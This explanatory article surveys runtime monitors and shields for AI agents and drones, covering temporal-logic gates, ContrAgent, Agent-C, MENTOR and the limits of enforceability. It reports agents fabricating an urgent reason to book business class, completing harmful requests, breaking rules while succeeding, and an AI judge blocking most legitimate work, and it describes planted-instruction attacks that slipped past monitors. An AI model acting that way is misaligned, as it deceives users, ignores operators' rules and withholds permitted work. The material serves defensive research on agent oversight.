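Long formulas can still produce very large automata, which ContrAgent avoids building in full. It stores only what the rest of the trace must satisfy and rewrites this remainder after each action, so the computation needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the session. For the refund rule, the remainder begins as the whole formula and becomes "true" after an approval or "false" after a premature refund. However, this method can detect violations late. If the remainder is "eventually email the customer, and never email the customer", the rule can no longer be satisfied,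 but the remainder may not simplify to "false" straight away.

### Verdicts while the run is still going

"Every request is eventually answered" is $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{answer})$ in LTLf. While a request is waiting, neither "satisfied" nor "violated" is right, because the answer may still come or the session may end without it. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts from the runtime verification literature:

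- *Permanently satisfied*: every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- *Permanently violated*: every possible continuation violates it.
- *Currently satisfied*: the rule would hold if the run ended now, but some continuation would break it.
- *Currently violated*: the rule would fail if the run ended now, but some continuation would repair it.

For the refund rule, Waiting means currently satisfied, and the other two states are permanent verdicts. The rule about requests gets a permanent verdict only when the session ends. Until then, it is currently violated while any request is unanswered and currently satisfied once every request has been answered, though another request can always arrive.

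A gate that blocks only permanent violations will therefore never block anything under this rule. This fits Ray's proof that no gate can enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". ContrAgent instead reminds the agent at the end of a session which obligations are still open, and records a failure if the agent leaves them open.

A stricter rule, $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow X\,\text{confirm})$, requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund, so the gate can reject any other action at that point. But the agent can still end the session without confirming.

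### Signal temporal logic

Engineers use signal temporal logic (STL) to write rules about quantities that change continuously, such as a drone's distance from a wall. Its predicates compare a measured signal with a number, and its temporal operators specify time windows. For example, $G_{[0,10]}(d \ge 5)$ means that the distance $d$ stays at or above 5 m for the next 10 seconds.

A plain true-or-false verdict would treat distances of 5.1 m and 50 m alike, so an STL formula also has a robustness value, $\rho$, which gives the margin by which the signal satisfies or violates it. For a single comparison, this is the distance from the limit. For "always", it is the smallest margin anywhere in the window:

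$\rho(d \ge 5,\; t) = d(t) - 5, \qquad \rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$

"Eventually" takes the largest margin in the window. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the drone's readings are 12, 8 and 6.5 m. The margins are 7, 3 and 1.5 m, so the robustness value is the smallest of these, 1.5 m. Because it is positive, the readings satisfy the rule, and they would still satisfy it if each was off by less than 1.5 m. If the 10 seconds aren't over yet, the final value can't exceed 1.5 m, because further readings can only lower the minimum. A fourth reading of 4.2 m would lower it to −0.8 m, and no later reading could undo the violation.

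The margin lets an operator raise an alarm before a violation, say whenever it falls below 2 m. But the monitor can miss a dip in the margin between two readings. If a rule combines a distance with a speed, the smaller of their margins (say 1.5 m and 0.2 m/s) is meaningless until someone puts both on a common scale. The margin for a distance rule also doesn't reflect how the drone is moving. A margin of 1.5 m is plenty for a hovering drone, but not for one approaching the wall at 10 m/s.

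### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sponsio Labs published ContrAgent in September 2026. Its code started from the company's open-source monitoring software.

ContrAgent's rules are assume-guarantee contracts, an idea from the design of physical systems. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's own behaviour. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service returns invalid data and the agent then issues an excessive refund, the report attributes the failure to the environment, which helps whoever has to fix it. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

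A language model drafts the contracts' formulas from a policy document, and a fixed procedure fills in the predicates. The system then translates each formula back into English for a person to review, which helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. The same contracts can block calls as they happen or grade recorded runs.

The live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written operating procedures. It covers seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Some tasks are ones that the procedure permits, and others are ones that the agent should refuse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each domain, Xiao and colleagues report these averages:

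| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The judge is as safe as ContrAgent, but it stops most legitimate work. Prompting also gets worse as procedures grow, and with ten or more constraints the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked just 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its contracts don't depend on how well the agent reads its instructions. The contracts can't make an agent more capable, though, and completion of permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68% with the weaker agent.

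Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from 23 models on the same benchmark and found that the contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Correcting the values of the most influential predicate raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points, so they conclude that the remaining 25% are violations that no contract covers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs. If ContrAgent stopped 55% of the violations that the unguarded agent commits, the share of forbidden tasks blocked would rise from 32% to about 69%, well below the 98% measured in the live test. The two tests may have drawn on different tasks, but Xiao and colleagues don't explain the gap. Until someone does, the 98% is best read as a result for the live test's tasks only.

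To test ContrAgent against AgentDojo's planted instructions, the researchers replayed recorded runs and checked which calls it would have blocked. The main contract stops any call with outside effects if its target came from a tool's output, the user never named that target, and it isn't among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this would have cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly stopped 0.8% of legitimate runs. On GPT-4o, a classifier bundled with the benchmark allowed 8% of attacks, compared with 11% for ContrAgent, but the agent finished only 42% of its ordinary tasks with the classifier, compared with 72% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's check takes about 0.16 milliseconds per call, and the classifier takes about 50.

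However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a deployed assistant has no such list. Xiao and colleagues also report 1.7% for contracts derived from the recorded attacks, but they tested those contracts on the same attacks and call the result a diagnostic. Of the attacks that got past the main contracts, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor that reads only tool calls can't catch them, whatever its rules. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent, and others had it give the attacker's answer in its reply.

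In its other two tests, ContrAgent grades recorded runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, 97% of ContrAgent's alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the unsafe records. Its combined score of 91.8% is well above GPT-4o's 74.4%, although a judge with a memory of past cases scored higher. The researchers wrote the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, which probably helped.

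The last test looked for agents that reach the right result in the wrong way. On $\tau^2$-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. Xiao and colleagues found no task on which it did so without breaking a rule. Almost all of this result comes from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude broke in 97 to 99% of its successful runs. If that rule is excluded, the share of tasks with four successful attempts and no violations rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. This is close to the success rate with violations ignored in retail, and somewhat lower in the other two domains. Unless the rules are weighted, a count of violations treats a minor breach of etiquette the same as a fraudulent refund.

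### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that handles the same kind of rule differently. Unlike the simple refund formula, it can compare data across steps. One of its rules requires that before the agent opens an order, it has successfully looked up the customer by email and the customer it found owns that order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C can query the shop's database.

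Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into formulas of first-order logic, which can express conditions on every step or on at least one step, and on the data at each step. When the agent proposes a call, a constraint solver (a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together) checks whether the trace, with this call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If the solver can't confirm this, Agent-C discards the call.

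The next step depends on the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C works inside text generation, so it can rewind to the start of the tool's name or of a single argument and have the model rewrite that part. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose enough of the generation process for this, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message instead. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, rewinding used up to 40% fewer input tokens than starting again, and the agent completed a few more tasks.

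Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from $\tau$-bench, the predecessor of $\tau^2$-bench. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, such as one in which a customer insists on returning someone else's laptop. With Agent-C, all five models followed the rules in every task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but 24% of adversarial ones, and completed the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial ones.

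Conformance here is the share of runs whose trace satisfies the formal rules. Agent-C discards every call that would break those rules, and Kamath and colleagues prove that it lets no such call through. A figure of 100% is therefore what the design should produce. It is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it leaves out a lot:

- **Finishing the job.** The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while following the rules ranged from 35% for Qwen3-14B on airline tasks to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks. For Claude on retail tasks this was an improvement, from 77% to 80%, but part of such gains is built in, since a task that an unguarded agent completes by breaking a rule counts as a failure.
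- **Whether the trace is true.** Some actions need the customer's consent, and consent enters the trace through a tool called *action_confirmed*, which simply records it. The rule checks that this call names the right action and the right order. It doesn't check that the customer said yes.
- **What the agent writes.** The rules cover tool calls, so a false or indiscreet sentence in a reply doesn't affect conformance.
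- **Runs that stop early.** A rule can require a later action, for example that the agent close every file it opens. If the agent stops before doing so, the run ends in an error state, and the proof of compliance for complete runs excludes such runs.

A formula can also misstate the policy it came from, so a run can satisfy the formula and still violate the policy. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the shop's policy, and Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same with these rules as with the hand-written ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one well-documented policy.

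The solver also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without Agent-C and 480 seconds with it, a 44% increase. Some of the increase may come from extra steps the rules require, such as authenticating the customer.

### Can a rule set ever fire?

A long list of rules can contain some that never do anything. For instance, no trace can trigger the rule "block a transfer if the day's total is above 500 dollars and the number of transfers so far is zero", even though it looks like a safeguard. Anyone maintaining such a list would want a tool that finds these rules in advance. Ray examines when such a tool can exist.

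Whether a tool can always determine if a rule set can ever fire depends on what the rules can do with counters. If rules can increase and decrease two counters and test whether each is zero, they can imitate any computer program, a classic result about Minsky machines. Ray turns such a program into a rule set by having the monitor carry out one instruction on its two counters each time the agent performs a certain harmless action. The monitor enters its Violated state if the program reaches its final instruction, so the rule set can fire exactly when the program eventually halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. The problem for rule sets of this kind is therefore also undecidable, meaning that no tool can determine for every one of them whether it can ever fire.

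No general method can predict whether a violation will ever happen, but the gate doesn't need to predict this. At each proposed action, it only has to update two numbers and check whether the result is a violation, which is easy.

Fortunately, many practical rules need much less. Ray describes a restricted class in which counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the count for one recipient never affects the count for another. It covers spending caps, daily quotas, "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access". Two simplifications make these rules checkable:

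1. With a cap of 500 dollars, every total above 500 has the same effect, because a total that never falls can't return below the cap. In whole dollars, a checker needs only 502 values: 0 to 500, and "more than 500".
2. Because recipients don't affect each other, a checker can examine a single imaginary recipient. If the cap can be broken for anyone, it can be broken for that one.

Together these reduce infinitely many possible situations to a finite number, which a program can search. Ray proves that the memory the search needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules (the problem is in the class PSPACE), although the search may still take a very long time.

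Even a simple rule like "Total refunds must never exceed total payments" falls outside this class, because it compares one counter with another. Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the full power of the two-counter machine, even if neither counter ever goes down. A shop can still enforce this rule at the gate, but it can't use Ray's method to check the rule in advance.

ContrAgent runs a more limited check on its own contracts, looking for sets that cannot all hold together. It treats each comparison, such as "at most 5 calls", as a true-or-false statement, and adds basic arithmetic facts, such as that a count can't be both at most 5 and above 7. These facts apply only within a single step, so they don't appear to rule out a count that is above 7 at one step and at most 5 at the next. The check could therefore pass a set of contracts that no real session could satisfy.

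## How does a shield prevent unsafe actions, and what can it not prevent?

A logic monitor that checks actions before they run can block the action that would complete a violation. This is often too late for a drone or a car, so a shield also has to block actions that lead into a trap, a state from which the system may no longer be able to avoid a violation. Finding the traps is hard, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how to do it for a drone that delivers packages among buildings.

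### Working backwards from a crash

The drone flies over a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. In the part of the grid the article works through, it can move one cell north or east at each step, but a south-west wind may push it north-east instead. For example, the command "north" takes it from 4A to 4B in calm air, but to 5B in a gust. The safety rule is that the drone must not hit a building.

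The strictest kind of shield ignores how likely a gust is. Its designers treat the flight as a two-player game, in which the drone picks a direction and an opponent then picks calm air or a gust, whichever is worse for the drone. An algorithm solves this game by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state, which here means every cell with a building.
2. Look for unmarked states in which every available action has at least one possible outcome in a marked state. Mark these as dangerous.
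3. Repeat the second step until it finds nothing new.
4. In each state that is still unmarked, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

In symbols, let $D_0$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $f(s,a,e)$ be the state that follows when the drone takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the opponent picks $e$. Each round then computes

$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } f(s,a,e) \in D_k \,\}$

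Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D and the rest of the grid is open. The numbers in this table give the round in which the algorithm marks each cell:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | 2 | 1 | building |
| A | safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | building |

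Cell 4A is dangerous because flying north from it may end in 5B, and flying east ends in 5A or 5B. Cell 4D is safe because the drone can fly north from it, past the corner of the building. In the second round the algorithm marks 3A and 3B, because either direction from them may lead to a cell marked in the first round. In the third round it marks 2A, and after that it finds no more cells to mark.

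The shield blocks "east" at 1A, even though 1A is four columns from the building, because that move could end in 2A. From 2A, three gusts in a row would carry the drone through 3B and 4C into the building at 5D, whichever way it steers. A monitor that intervenes only when the proposed action would itself be a violation would not have intervened at 2A.

The unmarked states form the winning region. Each has at least one action that cannot lead out of the region, so a drone that starts inside can stay inside forever. The time needed to compute the region grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions in the model.

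The same method handles rules that depend on the past. For the rule "once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds", the designer extends each state to include how long the valve has been open. Closing the valve after two seconds then leads to an unsafe state.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Some standard learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. Adding one to an algorithm without a masked version can be difficult.

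A post-shield is generally easier to add because it only overwrites unsafe choices, but it can disrupt learning. If the agent chooses east, the shield flies the drone north, and the training software credits the reward to east, the agent learns something false. The software should credit the reward to north, the action the shield carried out. Overwriting can also slow exploration. To limit this, the shield can pick a safe action similar to the one it rejected, or the next safe action on the agent's ranked list if the agent produces one.

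In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) define what each placement should guarantee besides safety. A pre-shield must offer every safe output, and a post-shield must leave the system's output alone unless safety would otherwise be in danger. They also build shields for rules with deadlines, which a system can break by doing nothing. For example, a light must go off within five time units of going on. As the deadline arrives, the shield has to switch the light off itself, even though the system has done nothing wrong yet and might have acted in time. Some of their post-shields also guarantee that control returns to the system within a fixed time after an error.

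If a shield stays the same throughout training, a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without it will also converge with it, because the environment and the shield together are just another environment to the agent.

### Allowing a little risk

Sensors and motors occasionally fail. A shield based on worst-case reasoning would have to allow for a failure at every step, so it could not approve any flight. The alternative is to estimate probabilities and limit the risk.

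A probabilistic shield usually looks a fixed number of steps ahead, for instance as far as the battery lasts. Without such a horizon, even a tiny risk at each step adds up to near-certain failure eventually, and the shield would have to be almost as strict as the worst-case version. Let $r_n(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. For any other state, $r_0(s) = 0$ and

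$r_n(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, r_{n-1}(s')$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$.

This distinguishes between states that the worst-case shield treats alike. In the grid above, suppose each move has a 5% chance of meeting a gust. From 4A the drone must make three moves north alongside the building, so its risk of crashing is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. From 3A it would crash only if at least two gusts hit it, and with the best steering the risk is about 0.7%. The worst-case shield treats both cells as unsafe, but a shield with a 5% limit on crash risk would let the drone fly on from 3A.

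However, the limit does not apply to the whole flight, as a puzzle in the article shows. An agent takes four steps, choosing at each one between action A, which is safe, and action B, which has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 10%, so the agent can choose B only once. If it chooses B at the first step and avoids the bad state, should the shield allow B again?

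The article's shield checks only whether the agent can still meet the limit from its current position. At the second step it can, because it could choose B at that step and A from then on. The same is true at the third and fourth steps. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that chooses B every time, and that agent's total risk is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%.

One alternative is to count past risks, so that an agent which has already chosen B may not choose it again. This keeps the total risk within 10%, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they still count a risk after it has turned out well. Another is to forbid B altogether. That works in the puzzle, but in other environments it often leaves the agent with no permitted action, even when a safe course exists. The article uses the forward-looking shield, so its $\varepsilon$ limits the risk that the agent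 must accept from any point onwards. It doesn't limit the risk of a whole mission if the agent keeps taking risks.

### Two experiments with delivery drones

The article tests both kinds of shield on simulated drones that learn a delivery route by trial and error. Each drone receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for colliding, and a small penalty for every step.

In the first experiment, the agent shares the grid with a second drone. The shield's designers assume that this drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however it behaves. The agent trained with a pre-shield never collided. An unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the second drone and earned a similar reward, but it had many collisions while learning and took several times as long to learn. The shielded agent learned faster because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the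 other drone.

The second experiment replaces the other drone with wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. It compares an unshielded agent with agents whose shields looked 20 steps ahead and had risk limits of 0, 3% and 5%. Lower limits meant fewer crashes during training. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a limit of 0, the agent flew all the way around the buildings. The agents with the 3% and 5% limits learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the agent with a limit of 0.

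These results are encouraging for learning speed, but they come from small simulated grids whose behaviour the shield's designers knew, so they provide little evidence about how a shield performs when its model is wrong. They also don't rule out the gambling problem, because an agent that took a 5% risk of crashing at each of 20 steps would have about a 64% chance of crashing overall.

### Continuous motion

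A real drone moves through continuous space, so designers cannot list its states. Könighofer and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that, for continuous systems in general, no algorithm can compute a shield that blocks only unsafe actions. Engineers therefore either work with simpler dynamics or accept a shield that also blocks some safe actions.

A control barrier function is a common tool for this. It is a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive in the states where the system may be and negative everywhere else. The shield limits how fast it may fall:

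$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$

Here $u$ is the command, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it can't fall at all. As long as some available command always satisfies the inequality, the system can't leave the permitted states.

For example, a drone at distance $d$ from a wall approaches it at speed $v$ and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/10$, so a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/10$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With $\gamma$ set to 1 per second and an approach speed of 10 m/s, the inequality allows the drone to accelerate by up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 m away. At 15 m it must brake by at least 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m, its stopping distance, it must brake as hard as it can. If the learned controller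 proposes a command outside these limits, the shield substitutes the nearest one inside them, even though a rule based on distance alone would not intervene yet.

The designer still has to find a barrier function, which makes the approach restrictive. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and colleagues that works only with affine barrier functions, which are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant. These are easy to compute, but they give the permitted region flat edges that seldom match the true limits. The designer therefore has to make the permitted region smaller than the truly safe one, and the shield blocks many safe actions.

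*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) shows what such shields look like as code. In one example, a neural network controls a quadcopter's tilt. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues produces a shield that predicts the next state from the network's command and plugs that state into a polynomial of degree four, called a barrier certificate. If the result is positive, the command would lead to an unsafe state, so the shield replaces the command with the output of a simple verified controller.

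Aegis, the system that Shi and colleagues built, uses neither the prediction nor the polynomial at runtime. Its shield computes a verified controller's command, $\kappa = -0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$, from the tilt $\eta$ and the rate of rotation $\omega$. It replaces the network's command with $\kappa$ whenever the two differ by more than 0.59. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.2$, $\kappa$ is about −0.50, so the shield would let a network command of −0.2 through but replace 0.3 with −0.50.

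Shi and colleagues report that Aegis's shields corrected every unsafe command in eight simulated control systems. Shields built with the earlier method added 2.2 times as much computing time and 3.9 times as much memory use, and they intervened about 1.5 times as often. However, Aegis's shields use a command's distance from a verified command as a proxy for danger, so they will also replace commands that are unusual but safe.

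### Which policies can a gate enforce at all?

There are policies that no gate can enforce, however good its model is. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls and operating systems do. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it sees a single run of the program and only the part that has already happened.

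Whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. "The public output must reveal nothing about the secret" doesn't meet this requirement, because whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. The monitor also can't let a run break the policy temporarily, even if a later step would repair it, because the program may stop before that step.

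An operator can often enforce a stricter safety property in place of the one they want. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This prevents the program from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks every harmless message after the read.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can observe time passing but can't stop it, so a gate that can only refuse actions can't enforce a one-hour deadline for confirmations.

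A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others on its behalf can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties while being sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

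A monitor can enforce the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both. If the confirmation never comes, the monitor never releases the payment, so the policy still holds.

A gate in front of irreversible tool calls can't hold a payment back like this, because it has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. That is why the same policy is the failing case in Ray's proof. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because that would alter runs in which the confirmation does arrive. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help either.

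Ray's theorem generalizes this example to an exact condition. A gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether the trace would still be acceptable after the proposed action. To enforce such a policy, the gate only has to refuse each action that would make the trace unacceptable. The theorem excludes policies that no run could satisfy.

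What a shield can prevent depends on the tools as well as the policy. If a payment service lets the assistant reserve money first and collect it later, the gate can allow the reservation and hold back the collection until the confirmation is ready. This restores the gate's ability to delay a payment, at least where the confirmation doesn't need a receipt for the finished payment. An operator could also give up transparency and block every payment, which would satisfy the policy but leave the assistant unable to make payments.

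Ray's theorem assumes that the predicates are correct and that a blocked action has no external effect. The second assumption fails for a moving machine. "Never hit a building" is a safety property, but no worst-case shield can enforce it for a drone that starts in cell 4A. A worst-case shield can enforce a requirement on a physical system only if the requirement is a safety property and the system starts inside the winning region.

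A shield can sometimes help enforce a requirement that is not a safety property, such as "the drone must eventually reach its destination." The shield can block any action that would leave too little battery to get there, so the destination always stays within reach. If the agent also keeps trying random actions some of the time, it will eventually arrive. The guarantee depends on the agent doing this, because the shield alone can't make the drone travel to its destination.

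### MENTOR

Office work has many requirements of this kind. For example, an assistant that never books the trip has not done its job, even if it breaks no rule. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a shield for agents that follow written manuals. The shield blocks tool calls and suggests what to do next.

The running example is a manual for business travel. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, may not book a flight of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and into constraints on the arguments of each tool call. Software then compiles the temporal logic into a game like the one in the drone example. The agent picks a tool call and the environment picks the result, such as a distance above or below 500 km,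 or a booking that succeeds or fails.

MENTOR marks two kinds of call in each state of this game. An unsafe call breaks a requirement at once or makes a later breach unavoidable, and MENTOR blocks it. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty, such as the booking. The agent may choose any safe call, but if it chooses one that makes no progress, MENTOR sends it a reminder of what is left to do.

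Suppose a traveller asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason. The agent first tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule, and suggests checking the distance. The check returns 700 km, so flights are allowed. When the agent then tries to book business class, MENTOR blocks that call too and suggests changing "business" to "economy". Without a shield, agents in the experiments often invented an urgent reason at this point.

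The call that ends the session is also unsafe while a duty is open, so MENTOR refuses it. The refusal pushes the agent to finish, but it can't make a booking succeed, and an agent that could never end its session would be stuck. In one set of experiments, the researchers therefore had MENTOR stop refusing after 25 tool calls. The duty remains unenforceable in Ray's sense.

MENTOR can deliver its decisions as text in the tool's output. With an open-weight model it can also intervene while the model writes the call, by setting the probability of unsafe tool names and arguments to zero and raising that of progressing ones. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of five attempts. These are some of their results with the text version:

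| Tasks | Agent | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 64% |
| Bank | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% |
| Bank | Qwen3 | 37% | 80% |
| Healthcare | Qwen3.6 | 87% | 92% |

Each domain has only 39 to 57 tasks, and most of the figures have a standard error of four to eight percentage points. Small gains, such as Haiku's on retail tasks, could be due to chance, but the gains on bank tasks are far too large to be explained that way. Even with MENTOR, the agents fail most retail tasks at least once in five attempts.

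The suggestions seem to account for much of the improvement. The researchers also tested AgentSpec, which enforces written rules but doesn't tell the agent what to do instead, and wrote its rules with MENTOR's translation process. On retail tasks, Google's open model Gemma 4 scored 16% without a shield, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. On one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden request in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those the agent never booked any flight. The suggestions may not explain the whole gap between the two systems, because AgentSpec interprets tool outputs with fixed text patterns and MENTOR uses a language model.

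Writing directly into the model's choices was usually less effective than giving it feedback as plain text. On bank tasks, for example, Qwen3 scored 63% with the direct method and 80% with text feedback. The direct method did help Llama 3.1 on some tasks where the model struggled to act on written feedback.

MENTOR's guarantee is weaker than the drone shield's. The researchers checked the translated rules against test cases that another language model wrote, which doesn't prove the rules match the manual. A language model also reads the traveller's request and any free-text tool results, and if it misreads them, the game is put in the wrong state. MENTOR doesn't check what the agent writes to people, and Anand and colleagues say it is not suitable for tasks that require a conversation.

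### Where the guarantee runs out

A shield's guarantees hold only if its model covers what can actually happen. The drone's model allows a gust to push it one cell off course. If a storm can push it two cells, some of the cells that the algorithm left unmarked are dangerous, and the shield will steer the drone into them without warning. A designer can guard against this by modelling stronger gusts than expected, but the shield will then block more moves.

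A monitor can also check the model during operation. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares the environment's behaviour with the model. While the two agree, the agent may take only actions that a proof covers. Once they disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try other actions, some of which could be unsafe. Training can then reward the agent for returning to states that the model describes. However, the monitor detects the error only after the environment has departed from the model.

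Even with a correct model, a shield can allow an unsafe action if it receives the wrong position for the system. In the grid above, the shield allows "north" at 4D. If the drone is at 4C but its sensors report 4D, the shield allows a move that may end in the building. A shield also can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. When the sensor data fit several possible states, a shield can be designed to allow only actions that are safe in all of them. Such a shield is much harder to compute, and it allows fewer actions as perception becomes more uncertain.

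Model size is a more practical obstacle. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle models with billions of states. But a block of airspace divided into 100 by 100 by 20 cells has 200,000 positions, so two drones in it have 40 billion combinations of positions, even before the model includes speed or wind. Leaving out details that don't affect safety makes the model smaller, but only up to a point.

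Another way to reduce computation is to look only a few steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues report that Giacobbe and colleagues did this for 31 Atari games, using 43 safety rules in total, and obtained the safest game-playing agents available at the time. The shield can also wait until the system is running and analyse only the states that the agent might reach next. This avoids storing a huge table, but nobody can guarantee how long each analysis will take. The method therefore suits a warehouse robot that can stand still while it waits, but not an aircraft.

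Finally, a shield can only choose among the available actions. If none is safe, the designers have to relax the requirement, for example by accepting a 5% risk instead of none. A system can also be left with no acceptable action during operation, such as when a gust stronger than the model allows pushes a drone out of the winning region, or when two shields with different rules leave no action that both accept. Designers need to choose a fallback in advance, such as braking, landing, taking the least risky action or switching to a backup controller. The shield's guarantee doesn't cover any of these fallbacks outside the winning region.

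## What happens when a rule depends on a learned judgement?

A logic monitor can enforce a spending cap exactly, because ordinary code can add up payments. It can't enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" exactly, because a learned evaluator has to judge what counts as personal data. How much this matters depends on how many rules need such a judgement and how a wrong judgement affects the rule's result.

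### How many rules need a judge?

At Carnegie Mellon University, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, first looked at what researchers require of their agents. They searched for papers published since 2022 and found 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. They then sorted these by how precisely each one states its requirements:

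| What the benchmark states | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 49 | 61% |
| General goals only | 19 | 24% |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 5 | 6% |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

The first two rows make up 85% of the benchmarks, and none of these gives a rule that a trace could be checked against. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but no instruction puts safety before the user's request. Another benchmark includes an instruction to refuse "anything unsafe" but doesn't define "unsafe". In one task in CRMArena-Pro, a set of sales tasks, asking whether a sales lead is qualified counts as a privacy violation. In another, the agent is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

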